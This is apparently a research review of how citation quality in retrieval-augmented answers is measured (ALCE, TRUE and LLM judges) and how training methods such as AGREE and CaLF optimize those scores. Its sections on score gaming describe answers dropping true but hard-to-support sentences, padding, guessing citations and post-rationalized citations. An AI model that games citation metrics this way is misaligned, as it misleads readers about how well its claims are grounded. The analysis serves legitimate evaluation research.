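| Judge | Full support | Partial support |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE model | 0.609 | n/a |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.467 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.688 | 0.168 |
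| GPT-4o | 0.769 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | 0.771 | 0.456 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on these examples | 0.946 | 0.919 |

The large LLMs recognized full support better than the TRUE model. Llama 3 8B did worse than TRUE, but its successor did not after training on the same kind of example. Without that training, none of the LLMs recognized partial support well, and Hu and colleagues found that they often mistook it for full support. Shared keywords seemed to mislead them. For example, an LLM might accept a text about a video game's designer as evidence for a claim about the name of its soundtrack because both mention the game.

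Hu and colleagues examined this leniency more closely in 200 examples of partial support. They split each answer into smaller facts and asked which facts the text supported. Human annotators accepted 58% of the facts, GPT-4 accepted 84% and Llama 3 70B accepted 85%. The TRUE model accepted 44%, which was closer to the human figure but too strict.

Splitting the answer also helped GPT-4o classify partial support. Its F1 for partial support was 0.615 when it was given one example of each category and judged the facts separately, compared with 0.507 when it judged the whole answer. Splitting may solve the problem that Gao and colleagues left open, ChatGPT's poor detection of partial support.

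However, Hu and colleagues may have run the TRUE model with its inputs reversed. Their printed entailment prompt has the answer as the premise and the cited text as the hypothesis, which is the opposite of ALCE's order. In that order, the model would test whether the answer supports the cited text. The mistake could be only in the printed prompt, but another of their results suggests that they did run the model this way.

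They also labeled 215 examples from ALCE by hand and tested the TRUE model on them. It classified only 54% correctly, compared with 85.1% of sentences in Gao and colleagues' study. Its F1 scores were 0.31 for supported examples and 0.65 for unsupported ones. These figures imply that it accepted only about 22 of the 104 supported examples, or roughly a fifth, compared with about 87% of the sentences that people considered supported in Gao and colleagues' study.

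Reversing the prompt would produce this kind of failure, since a single sentence can rarely prove everything in a 100-word passage. The reversal would do less harm on the generated examples, where most of the cited texts are only about 25 tokens long. A harder selection of examples or stricter labeling could also explain some of the gap. Until someone repeats the test with the order confirmed, the F1 of 0.609 is weak evidence that LLM judges are better than the TRUE model as ALCE uses it.

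### An LLM judge checked by researchers

Hwang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on much longer texts. In their benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, systems write research reports that answer real questions about computer science. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks out the claims in a report and decides whether the cited sources support them. Citation recall is the share of claims with full support, and citation precision counts citations that give full or partial support.

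At first, the experts chose which claims to check, and their choices often differed from the judge's. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which 15 researchers in AI and language processing assessed 80 of the claims the judge had assessed. The researchers and the judge agreed on 69% of the claims and 75% of the citations. Without the claims from one system, Elicit, which the researchers often found confusing, agreement rose to 75% for claims and 81% for citations.

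When the judge and the researchers disagreed about a claim, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases. Of all the claims, it accepted about 26% that the researchers rejected, and rejected about 5% that they accepted. In ALCE, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out across sentences, but here they would make the judge's recall about 22 points higher than the researchers'. With only 80 claims, each of these figures is uncertain by several points, but the lean toward acceptance is too strong to be due to chance.

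The 69% and ALCE's 85.1% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show which kind of judge is better. ALCE scores sentences from short answers about general subjects, using passages of about 100 words, while ScholarQA-CS2 scores claims from technical reports, using excerpts from scientific papers. ScholarQA-CS2's human judges were also specialists, who may have noticed gaps that ALCE's annotators would have missed.

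A stronger LLM might not agree with human judges more closely. Hwang and colleagues reran the benchmark with several other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared the overall scores with the experts' preferences between reports. Agreement was between about 51% and 57% for every judge. The experts agreed with one another on only 55% of comparisons, so differences in what they valued in a report caused much of the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues didn't repeat the check of the 80 claims with the other judges, so their results don't show whether a newer model would be less lenient about citations.

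## What behaviour do the citation scores reward?

A system can raise its citation scores by finding better passages and citing them more accurately. It can also raise them by changing what it writes. Suppose an answer has four sentences with one citation each, and the citations support three of them. Recall and precision are both 3/4. If the TRUE model makes no mistakes, single changes to this answer have the following effects:

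| Change | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the unsupported sentence to match its passage | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Delete the unsupported sentence | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Keep the unsupported sentence but remove its citation | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| Add an easy sentence with a good citation | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Add a second passage that proves a supported sentence | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| Add a useless citation to a supported sentence | 3/4 | 3/5 |
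| Remove the citation from a supported sentence | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| Remove all the citations | 0/4 | 0 |

A system gains nothing by leaving out citations, because an uncited sentence has a recall of 0 and the scoring programs give a precision of 0 to an answer with no citations. A useless extra citation lowers only precision.

### Choosing which sentences to write

Deleting a sentence that is hard to support raises recall from 3/4 to 3/3, even if the sentence is true and the reader needs it. More generally, suppose an answer has $n$ sentences and a recall of $R$, and the system could add a sentence that has a probability $p$ of full support. The expected recall becomes

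$$\frac{nR + p}{n + 1}$$

Adding a sentence raises the expected recall only if the sentence's chance of support, $p$, is higher than the current recall, $R$. With four sentences and a recall of 0.75, a new sentence with a 60% chance of support would lower the expected recall to 0.72. A system that aimed only at recall would therefore leave out any sentence less likely than average to have support.

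ALCE's correctness score discourages some of these deletions. If the deleted sentence contains one of two short answers to an ASQA question, EM recall falls from 2/2 to 1/2. But if it contains a caveat or explains why two dates are both defensible, EM recall stays the same.

Padding the original answer with four easy, well-cited sentences would raise its recall from 3/4 to 7/8. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how low-value citations can distort an average. Someone asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, and the answer cites sources for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", the information requested. ALCE would handle this sentence fairly well because it checks the whole sentence against its citations, but it would still give full marks to a separate sentence saying that *The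 Choice* is a novel.

A system can also raise its citation recall by merging unsupported sentences. If two of an answer's four sentences lack support, recall is 2/4. Joining those two into one sentence raises it to 2/3, although the answer makes the same claims with the same evidence.

### Choosing what to cite

Adding a citation to an uncited sentence can raise recall but can't lower it, so even a guess is worthwhile for recall. It raises expected precision only if the new citation is more likely to count as precise than the answer's average citation.

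Citation F1 sets a lower bar. If $m$ of an answer's $n$ sentences have one citation each, and $e$ of those citations support their sentences, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2e}{n + m}$$

If the system cites a passage for one more sentence, and the passage has probability $p$ of supporting it, the expected F1 becomes $2(e + p)/(n + m + 1)$. The extra citation raises expected F1 whenever $p$ is more than half of the current F1. For example, an answer with ten sentences, eight citations and six supported sentences has an F1 of about 0.67. Adding a citation with a 50% chance of being right would raise the expected F1 to 0.68 but lower the expected precision from 0.75 to 0.72. To maximise expected F1, the system would add any citation to this answer that had more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

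Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed redundant sources, so citing a second passage that fully supports a sentence does not lower precision. In a one-sentence answer, precision goes from 1/1 to 2/2. When another citation in the answer is bad, the second passage raises precision because it adds a good citation to the average. If the system cited three passages for each supported sentence in the original four-sentence answer, each sufficient on its own, precision would rise from 3/4 to 9/10. The bad citation would still be there, and the reader would have six more passages to check.

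### Staying close to the source

Suppose the unsupported sentence reads "The Revolutionary War ended in 1783" and cites a passage that reports only the signing of the Treaty of Paris. A reader who knows some history would accept the inference, but the passage doesn't state that the war ended. If the system instead writes that negotiators signed the treaty in 1783, recall rises from 3/4 to 4/4, even though the reader learns less.

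Copying also avoids some of the TRUE model's errors. In the human study, ALCE rejected about 13% of the sentences that people considered supported, whereas a copied passage lost only about one point of recall. A system whose sentences were all well supported might therefore score about 87 writing in its own words and 99 copying, though this comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

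Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit, which used human judges. They used BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, to measure how closely each statement matched the supporting text on the cited page.

| Search engine | BLEU | Citation precision | Perceived utility, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 72.7 | 4.56 |
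| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6 | 4.62 |

The correlation between BLEU and precision is 0.80, but it drops to about −0.4 when Bing Chat is excluded and only three systems remain. Precision and perceived utility have a correlation of −0.96, which is also weak evidence because it comes from only four systems.

An answer copied from its sources can have accurate citations and still not address the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited.

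### Reranking as a test of optimization

Gao and colleagues ran the first experiment that selected answers by ALCE's own scores. They reranked ChatGPT's output by keeping the one of four answers with the highest automatic citation recall, without changing the model. The table compares ordinary ChatGPT with the reranked version on the full benchmark, with correctness measured by EM recall, recall-5 and claim recall.

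| Dataset | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 73.6 → 84.8 | 72.5 → 81.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| QAMPARI | 20.5 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 21.4 | 20.8 → 22.8 |
| ELI5 | 51.1 → 69.3 | 50.0 → 67.8 | 12.0 → 11.4 |

Citation precision rose with citation recall because a citation counts as precise only if its sentence is fully supported. Correctness hardly changed on ASQA and ELI5, so reranking probably didn't work mainly by choosing answers that left out hard material. Reranking had little room to improve citation recall on QAMPARI, presumably because ChatGPT's four lists for a question tended to score similarly on it.

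The human study, which used a smaller sample, shows how much of the improvement was real. The table gives each rise in points.

| Dataset and score | Rise according to ALCE | Rise according to people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA recall | 8.6 | 4.6 | 53% |
| ELI5 recall | 10.2 | 8.9 | 87% |
| ASQA precision | 6.4 | 5.3 | 83% |
| ELI5 precision | 10.2 | 8.2 | 80% |

People confirmed about half of the gain in recall on ASQA and nearly 90% of it on ELI5. These shares are imprecise because they are based on no more than 100 questions per dataset, so chance could explain much of the difference between them.

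Some exaggeration is unavoidable when a metric with errors picks the winner. Suppose that an answer's automatic recall is its true recall plus a random error, and that both vary normally and independently among a model's answers to the same question. If the true recall has variance $\sigma_t^2$ and the error has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the expected share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

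A share of 53% would mean that the errors varied almost as much as the true quality of the answers. ChatGPT may have cited about equally well each time it answered an ASQA question, which would give the errors more influence over the choice.

In this model, sampling more answers increases the gain without changing the share of it that is real. This would not hold if the TRUE model consistently overrated a certain style of writing, because a larger sample would contain more extreme examples of that style. Reranking is also a mild form of optimization because it can choose only among answers the language model already writes, while training can make a favored style more common.

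### Truth, better sources and unnecessary citations

Suppose a search returns two pages that give different dates for the same event. A system can copy either date, cite the matching page and receive full marks for its citations. A wrong date may lower its correctness score on ASQA, but correctness on ELI5 depends only on three sub-claims from the reference answer, so an error elsewhere in the response doesn't lower the score.

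Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between verifiability and factuality and point out that readers may not check the sources, especially when the answer sounds confident.

As Xu and colleagues objected in *CiteEval*, ALCE also can't tell whether a better source was available.

People disagree about which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Wallat and colleagues consider a citation inappropriate if it merely supports something already stated in the question. ALCE follows Liu and colleagues' stricter rule and gives every sentence in an answer equal weight. An answer with three supported sentences out of four has a recall of 3/4, whether the unsupported sentence is a closing remark or the fact the reader asked for.

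### Did the model use the passage?

A passage can support a sentence even if it played no part in producing it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The passage is among those the model retrieved.
- The passage supports the statement.
- The passage had a causal effect on the statement.

ALCE does not test the third condition. If a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage that says so, it may have read the fact there, or it may have known the fact from training and then looked for a passage that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization. The sentence and the citation are identical in both cases, so the ALCE scores are too.

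ALCE's closed-book system is an extreme case because it attached citations only after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not show where ChatGPT had found a fact. Some citations still received credit because the passages happened to support the text. A better search program could raise the system's low scores without making the citations more faithful.

To look for post-rationalization in a model that cites as it writes, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The test had three steps:

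1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and they checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The added phrase gives no new evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had classed it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

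The abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The test measures how often the model cites a passage because of a planted phrase. It doesn't measure how many of the model's original citations were unfaithful, because a model that can be misled by a planted phrase may still have used the passage it first cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. They added a control, which is the same context without the planted words, and subtracted one citation rate from the other:

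$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If citations anywhere in the new answer count, the altered passage appears to attract a citation in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the rate is 100%, because the researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% may not have this problem, but they ran no control to check.

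For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, Khan and Bhuyan found an effect of 14.0% on Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries), 9.1% on QAMPARI, and 14.8% and 2.9% on two other datasets. These rates are far below 57%, but the studies differ in method as well as model. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source, whereas Command R+ could cite both. They also counted cases in which the planted words did not reappear.

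In one case, the Qwen model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still available.

ALCE would probably catch this error, since the altered summary doesn't establish that Ledger played the role in that film. The planting test shows that a model may choose citations by matching words. This can produce bad citations that ALCE detects, as well as good ones that it can't distinguish from faithful citations. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply have been following its prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages, since the planted words were in the passage it cited. They did not check by hand how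 often this explanation applied.

Looking inside a model offers more direct evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered simple factual questions. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other. After each change, they measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

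The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the important match was "Uganda", and the model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be partly separate from producing the answer. Making the components they had identified 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations, which supports the claim that these components affect citing.

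This experiment tested one model, mostly on very short documents. It examined whether the model cites, not how it chooses among several passages that could each support the answer. It shows how a model could cite a source accurately without using it carefully, but not how often this happens in ALCE.

### The case for the scores

Gao and colleagues built the citation scores to measure whether a reader can verify an answer. A supporting passage serves that purpose even if the model found it after writing the sentence. When the model found the passage matters more if someone treats the citation as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues are particularly concerned about law and medicine, where documents can be hard to interpret and a reader may trust the model to have understood them.

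The separate correctness score also limits several of the shortcuts, and Huang and colleagues kept this limit in training by rewarding both correctness and citations. The limit is weaker when a researcher optimizes or reports only citation F1.

A careful reader may also want close paraphrase. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had 31 people evaluate seven systems' answers to 480 questions, ranging from lists of extracts to free summaries. People took over 40% longer to verify paraphrased sentences than direct quotations. For one system that wrote its answers first and added citations later, they took about three times as long to verify a sentence as they did for quotations, and they found full support for only 43.4% of its sentences.

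But people generally rated the freer answers as more useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers listed facts about each director and left the reader to compare them, while a freer answer began with "No" and gave the two nationalities.

ALCE's definition of support allows this kind of answer. Worledge and colleagues distinguish a paraphrase, which carries the same information as its source, from an entailed sentence, which may leave out details or draw a conclusion. In their notation, $Q$ is the cited text and $u$ is the sentence:

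$$\text{paraphrase: } Q \Leftrightarrow u \qquad \text{entailed sentence: } Q \Rightarrow u$$

Citation recall requires only the second relation, so a perfect judge would give the comparison of the two directors full marks. The scores favour copying partly because the TRUE model makes errors and partly because a sentence that departs from its source's wording may claim more than the source establishes.

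Citations could stay accurate even with freer wording. When Worledge and colleagues had GPT-4 select quotations and then rewrite them in different styles, 95% to 100% of the citations in every style supported at least one claim in their sentence. They recommend wording close to the source for high-stakes questions, where people often need to check the answer, and freer wording where verification matters less.

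## Which training methods used ALCE's scores as a target?

Researchers who train a model to cite can use ALCE's citation scores in three ways:

- The scores can act as a reward, so that the model gets a positive or negative number for each sentence and citation it writes. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with rewards of this kind.
- The scores can filter or rank training data. The model writes several answers, a program scores them, and the researchers train the model on the best ones. Huang, Hu and colleagues did this too. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation*, did it with a method called AGREE. Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, did it with one called CaLF.
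- The scores can serve only as a final test of a model trained on some other signal. FRONT, the method of Huang, Feng and colleagues, falls into this group. So does APO, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*, introduced. Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues released in 2023, was an earlier example.

The table shows how each method used the scores and which model judged the citations during training.

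| Method | Base models | Use of ALCE's scores | Judge in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Hu and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Ranking rule, then reward | TRUE model for ranking, a smaller entailment model for the reward |
| AGREE | text-bison-001, LLaMA-2-13B | Ranking rule, recall only | TRUE model |
| CaLF | Llama-2-7B-Chat and two versions of Mistral 7B | Filter, slightly adapted | AlignScore |
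| FRONT | LLaMA-2-7B and 13B | Test only | Model trained on human labels |
| APO | LLaMA-2-13B | Test only | Self-RAG's 7B model |
| Self-RAG | LLaMA-2-7B and 13B | Test only | Critique marks in data from GPT-4 |

All six methods have published scores on ALCE, but only three used its definitions in training. Two of those three used the TRUE model to select training data, and none used its outputs as a reward for reinforcement learning. One reason is the compute required. The TRUE model has 11 billion parameters, more than most of the models in the table, and it would have to check every sentence generated during reinforcement learning. Huang, Hu and colleagues switched to a smaller judge for reinforcement learning for efficiency.

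Six methods from 2023 and 2024 aren't enough to establish what share of all training work used ALCE's scores as a target, especially since their papers mostly compare the methods with one another. Researchers have continued to use the scores as a test. Danilevsky and colleagues reported them in 2025, and Peng and colleagues in 2026.

### Rewards for sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues began with distillation, training LLaMA-2-7B to imitate the answers of a stronger model, ChatGPT, to about 3,000 questions. The questions came evenly from the training portions of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. Without this step, LLaMA-2-7B cited sources for very few of its sentences.

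They then rewarded three things. Suppose an answer contains $h$ of the $t$ items in the reference, which are short answers in ASQA and sub-claims in ELI5. It has $n$ sentences, $e$ of them supported, and $m$ citations, $k$ of them precise by ALCE's definition. The total reward is

$$R = w_1\big(h - (t - h)\big) + w_2\big(e - (n - e)\big) + w_3\big(k - (m - k)\big)$$

All three weights were 0.2. On QAMPARI, missing items stop counting against the model once it has found five.

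For example, an ASQA answer might give one of two short answers in four sentences, each with one citation, and only three of the sentences might be supported. The correctness part is 0 because one short answer is present and one is missing. The recall and precision parts are 0.4 each, so $R = 0.8$. Adding the missing short answer to an existing sentence would raise $R$ by 0.4. Adding another supported sentence with one citation would also raise it by 0.4, even if that sentence were of no use to the reader.

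This reward is a sum and ALCE's scores are averages, so they rank some answers differently. Adding a sentence to the example raises its expected citation recall only if the sentence has more than a 75% chance of being supported, but raises the expected reward if the chance is above 50%. The reward also encourages guessing, because an uncited sentence lowers it by 0.2. On average, the model does better by citing any passage with more than a 25% chance of supporting the sentence.

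The model learned from these rewards in two stages. In rejection sampling, it built answers one sentence at a time, writing two continuations for each of up to eight partial answers. A program calculated $R$ for every continuation and kept the best eight. The highest-scoring finished answer became a training example. Huang, Hu and colleagues adapted this search from Self-RAG. They allowed at most five sentences for ASQA and ELI5, which limited how much the model could gain by writing more.

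The second stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model wrote its own answers and received citation rewards at each citation's closing bracket, sentence rewards at each sentence's last token, and the correctness reward at the end of the answer. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the model it started from.

The table gives the results on new questions. Each citation column shows recall, then precision. Correctness is EM recall on ASQA and claim recall on ELI5.

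| Model | ASQA citations | ASQA correctness | ELI5 citations | ELI5 correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, prompted | 14.1 / 15.3 | 34.2 | 14.4 / 8.9 | 7.8 |
| After distillation | 74.8 / 68.0 | 35.6 | 49.7 / 45.7 | 12.0 |
| After rejection sampling | 76.7 / 74.4 | 40.1 | 58.8 / 55.0 | 11.7 |
| After rejection sampling and PPO | 77.8 / 76.3 | 40.1 | 60.9 / 60.2 | 11.5 |
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7 / 71.0 | 40.0 | 50.9 / 47.6 | 13.5 |

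Most of the improvement came from imitating ChatGPT, before training used rewards based on ALCE's scores. This distillation raised citation recall on ASQA by about 61 points, and the rewards added 3. On ELI5, distillation added 35 points and the rewards 11. On QAMPARI, the rewards raised recall only from 18.7 to 19.5. The rewards had the largest effect on citation precision for long-form answers, raising it by 8 points on ASQA and 15 on ELI5.

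Giving each reward at the part of the answer that earned it also helped. Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a second model with the same total reward, given once for the whole answer. On ELI5, this second model scored 55.6 for citation recall and 50.6 for precision, while the model that received separate rewards scored 60.9 and 60.2.

Claim recall on ELI5 fell from 12.0 to 11.5, which could be chance in a test of about 1,000 questions, and the final model still scored below ChatGPT. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that they gave correctness too little weight. The formula supports this explanation, because an ELI5 reference has three sub-claims, so correctness can contribute between −0.6 and 0.6, while five sentences with one citation each can contribute between −2 and 2.

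### What each reward contributed

To separate the effects, Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a model for each dataset with rejection sampling alone and left out some of the rewards. Each cell gives citation recall, then correctness, which for QAMPARI is recall-5.

| Rewards | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 77.7 / 40.2 | 20.6 / 17.5 | 61.3 / 11.9 |
| Correctness only | 49.5 / 41.3 | 16.0 / 23.1 | 41.1 / 13.6 |
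| Citations only | 79.4 / 39.8 | 20.3 / 12.6 | 62.9 / 11.2 |

The ASQA model already cited fairly well after distillation, with a citation recall of 69.3, but rewarding correctness alone lowered its recall by about 20 points. Its precision was still 67.5, which suggests that the drop came mostly from missing citations rather than bad ones. If the model never gave a sentence more than one citation, it left about a quarter of its sentences uncited.

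Dropping the correctness reward did much less harm on ASQA, where EM recall fell by only 0.4 points. A sentence that stays close to a relevant passage will often contain the short answer anyway. On QAMPARI, recall-5 fell from 17.5 to 12.6. The share of the model's listed items that were correct also fell, from 20.7% to 17.6%, so it wasn't simply listing fewer and safer items.

The ASQA answer lengths are consistent with an incentive to write more. The model trained only on citation rewards averaged 55.9 tokens per answer, almost as many as the one trained only on correctness rewards, so covering more of the reference can't be the only reason for longer answers.

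### The errors that remained

Huang, Hu and colleagues inspected 30 answers from the final model, ten per dataset, and sorted the citation errors they found. Their percentages fit a total of 19 errors:

| Error | Share | Implied number |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads a single passage | 52.6% | 10 |
| Combines several passages wrongly | 10.5% | 2 |
| Cites a passage with no bearing on the sentence | 31.6% | 6 |
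| Takes a fact from one passage and cites another | 5.3% | 1 |

Misreadings were common on QAMPARI. When asked which bands Michael Kiske belongs to, the model listed "Kiske" and cited a passage in which that is the title of his solo album. On an ELI5 question about spin in quantum mechanics, the model explained spin states and cited two of its passages, though none of them mentioned spin states. The reward for guessing could encourage such errors, but 19 errors are too few to tell.

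The paper also reports, without measuring the change, that answers became more extractive after training, meaning closer to the wording of the passages. Training on the citation scores would be expected to have this effect.

### AGREE and the ranking of answers by recall

Ye and colleagues had used the TRUE model to choose training data a few months earlier. AGREE needs only questions, with no reference answers, and Ye and colleagues took 4,500 of them from three datasets outside ALCE. For each question, the procedure is:

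1. The base model writes several answers from five retrieved passages.
2. The TRUE model scores each passage against each sentence. A program cites the best passage if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise marks the sentence as unsupported.
3. The program keeps the answer with the highest grounding score.
4. The base model trains on that answer, its citations and a list of its unsupported sentences.

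The grounding score is the average of the TRUE model's verdicts over the sentences, which is the same as ALCE's citation recall. AGREE doesn't calculate precision, but step 2 gives each sentence at most one citation, so the training data can't contain surplus citations or examples of sentences that need two passages together.

For text-bison-001, a Google model, this training raised citation recall on ASQA from 47.3 to 65.9 and precision from 49.8 to 70.5, while EM recall stayed at 39.5. When the trained model answers a new question and lists the unsupported sentences, a program can search again for evidence on those sentences, and the model can then rewrite the answer. With this step, citation recall reached 73.2 and precision 77.0.

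On QAMPARI, AGREE's training raised citation recall from 22.7 to 60.1, far above the other methods, but did not improve recall-5. Answer format may explain part of the increase. The prompted model had worked examples to imitate, while the trained model had none and may have written sentences instead of a plain list. The QAMPARI figure is therefore a poor basis for comparing AGREE with other methods.

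Ye and colleagues acknowledge that AGREE inherits the TRUE model's limits in both training and testing. They warn that the trained model may learn to avoid citations that support only part of a sentence, because the TRUE model recognizes only full support. They propose human-labeled examples of partial support as a remedy.

As in the work of Huang, Hu and colleagues, the quality of the imitated answers mattered a great deal. LLaMA-2-13B's citation recall on ASQA was 50.2 after training on its own best answers and 58.5 after training on the best answers from text-bison-001.

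### CaLF and a filter with a different judge

Aly and colleagues filtered training data by all three of ALCE's main criteria, but used AlignScore as the judge instead of ALCE's model. AlignScore has 355 million parameters and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistent a sentence is with a source.

CaLF starts from four questions with cited answers. The model being trained writes varied answers to further questions, and a program makes extra versions of them by swapping citations. An answer enters the training data only if its citation recall, citation precision and correctness all exceed a threshold. The model trains on the accepted answers, writes new ones and repeats the cycle until the share of accepted answers stops rising.

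The definitions are close to ALCE's, but a citation can count as precise even if its sentence isn't fully supported, so two useless passages could both count as precise. The separate recall threshold keeps most answers with such citations out of the training data.

Aly and colleagues also changed how the model learns from an accepted answer. Ordinary fine-tuning gives each token equal weight. CaLF multiplies the loss for token $y_t$ by a weight $w_t$:

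$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t \log p(y_t \mid q, P, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $P$ the retrieved passages and $y_{<t}$ the answer so far. The weight reflects how much the token contributed to AlignScore's output, and citation marks get the full weight of 1. In a sentence about Wright King playing Galen in *Planet of the Apes*, for example, the tokens of the actor's name get higher weights than "of" or "was".

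The table gives citation F1 for three models of about 7 billion parameters. The middle column under each dataset shows the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on the four initial examples.

| Model | ASQA, prompted | ASQA, fine-tuned | ASQA, CaLF | ELI5, prompted | ELI5, fine-tuned | ELI5, CaLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 66.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 22.3 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 19.5 | 49.9 | 66.0 |
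| MistralOrca | 55.6 | 62.6 | 81.5 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 73.1 |

The two prompted scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat and the claim recall of 17.7 on ELI5 are identical to those Peng and colleagues later reported in *FineRef*. *FineRef* probably took its baseline from CaLF, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence of how well that model cites.

Both parts of the method improved citation recall. For MistralOrca on ASQA, the filtered data raised it from 57.5 to 75.8, and the weighted loss raised it to 84.1. On ELI5, the filtered data added only 4 points, and the weighted loss added almost 11.

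CaLF transferred well from ELI5 to ASQA but less well from ASQA to ELI5. MistralOrca had an F1 of 79.5 on ASQA after training on ELI5, almost as high as after training on ASQA. Its F1 on ELI5 was 57.3 after training on ASQA, compared with 73.1 after training on ELI5. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, training on ASQA instead of ELI5 lowered F1 on ELI5 from 66.5 to 36.5, which was below its prompted score.

### The effect of training and testing with the same judge

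A model trained on the TRUE model's judgments may learn what the TRUE model accepts, including its mistakes, and those mistakes would then raise the trained model's test score. Aly and colleagues measured this effect by changing the judge that filtered CaLF's training data while keeping the TRUE model as the test judge.

They also recorded each judge's AUC on the summarization part of the benchmark in *TRUE*. AUC is 100 if a judge always scores consistent texts higher than inconsistent ones and 50 if it does no better than chance.

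| Judge that filtered the training data | Benchmark AUC | Citation F1 on ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa model from Steen and colleagues | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE model | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| T5 model from Gekhman and colleagues | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Among the other three judges, more accurate judges gave better results. A straight line fitted to their scores predicts an F1 of about 74 for the TRUE model, but its actual F1 was 8 points higher. It also beat a judge that was clearly more accurate on the benchmark. Aly and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the TRUE model's biases leaked into the evaluation.

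The 8 points are a rough estimate, since they come from a reduced version of CaLF with only 32 filtered examples and no weighted loss. They may also include some real improvement, if the TRUE model is better at judging ALCE's passages than its benchmark result suggests. Human ratings of the four trained models would have settled whether they do.

An effect of this size would matter for the results of Huang, Hu and colleagues, who used the TRUE model in their rejection sampling. Rejection sampling raised citation recall by 9 points on ELI5 and 2 on ASQA. Their PPO stage used a different entailment model, attrscore-flan-t5-xl, so its gains can't come directly from learning the TRUE model's errors. PPO on its own raised recall by less than 2 points on both datasets, but raised precision by about 4 points on ASQA and 5 on ELI5. PPO's smaller recall gain doesn't prove that the larger gain from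 rejection sampling was inflated, because the two also differ as training methods.

When the two judges were different models, human evaluation confirmed the improvement. Aly and colleagues had people evaluate 30 answers per dataset from each of two versions of MistralOrca, one trained with CaLF and one fine-tuned on four examples. By human judgement, CaLF raised citation F1 from 65.2 to 93.7 on ASQA and from 68.7 to 82.7 on ELI5. The automatic gains were 19 and 15 points, so ALCE understated the improvement on ASQA and was about right on ELI5. ALCE had overstated the gains on both datasets in the reranking experiment, where the TRUE model chose the answers.

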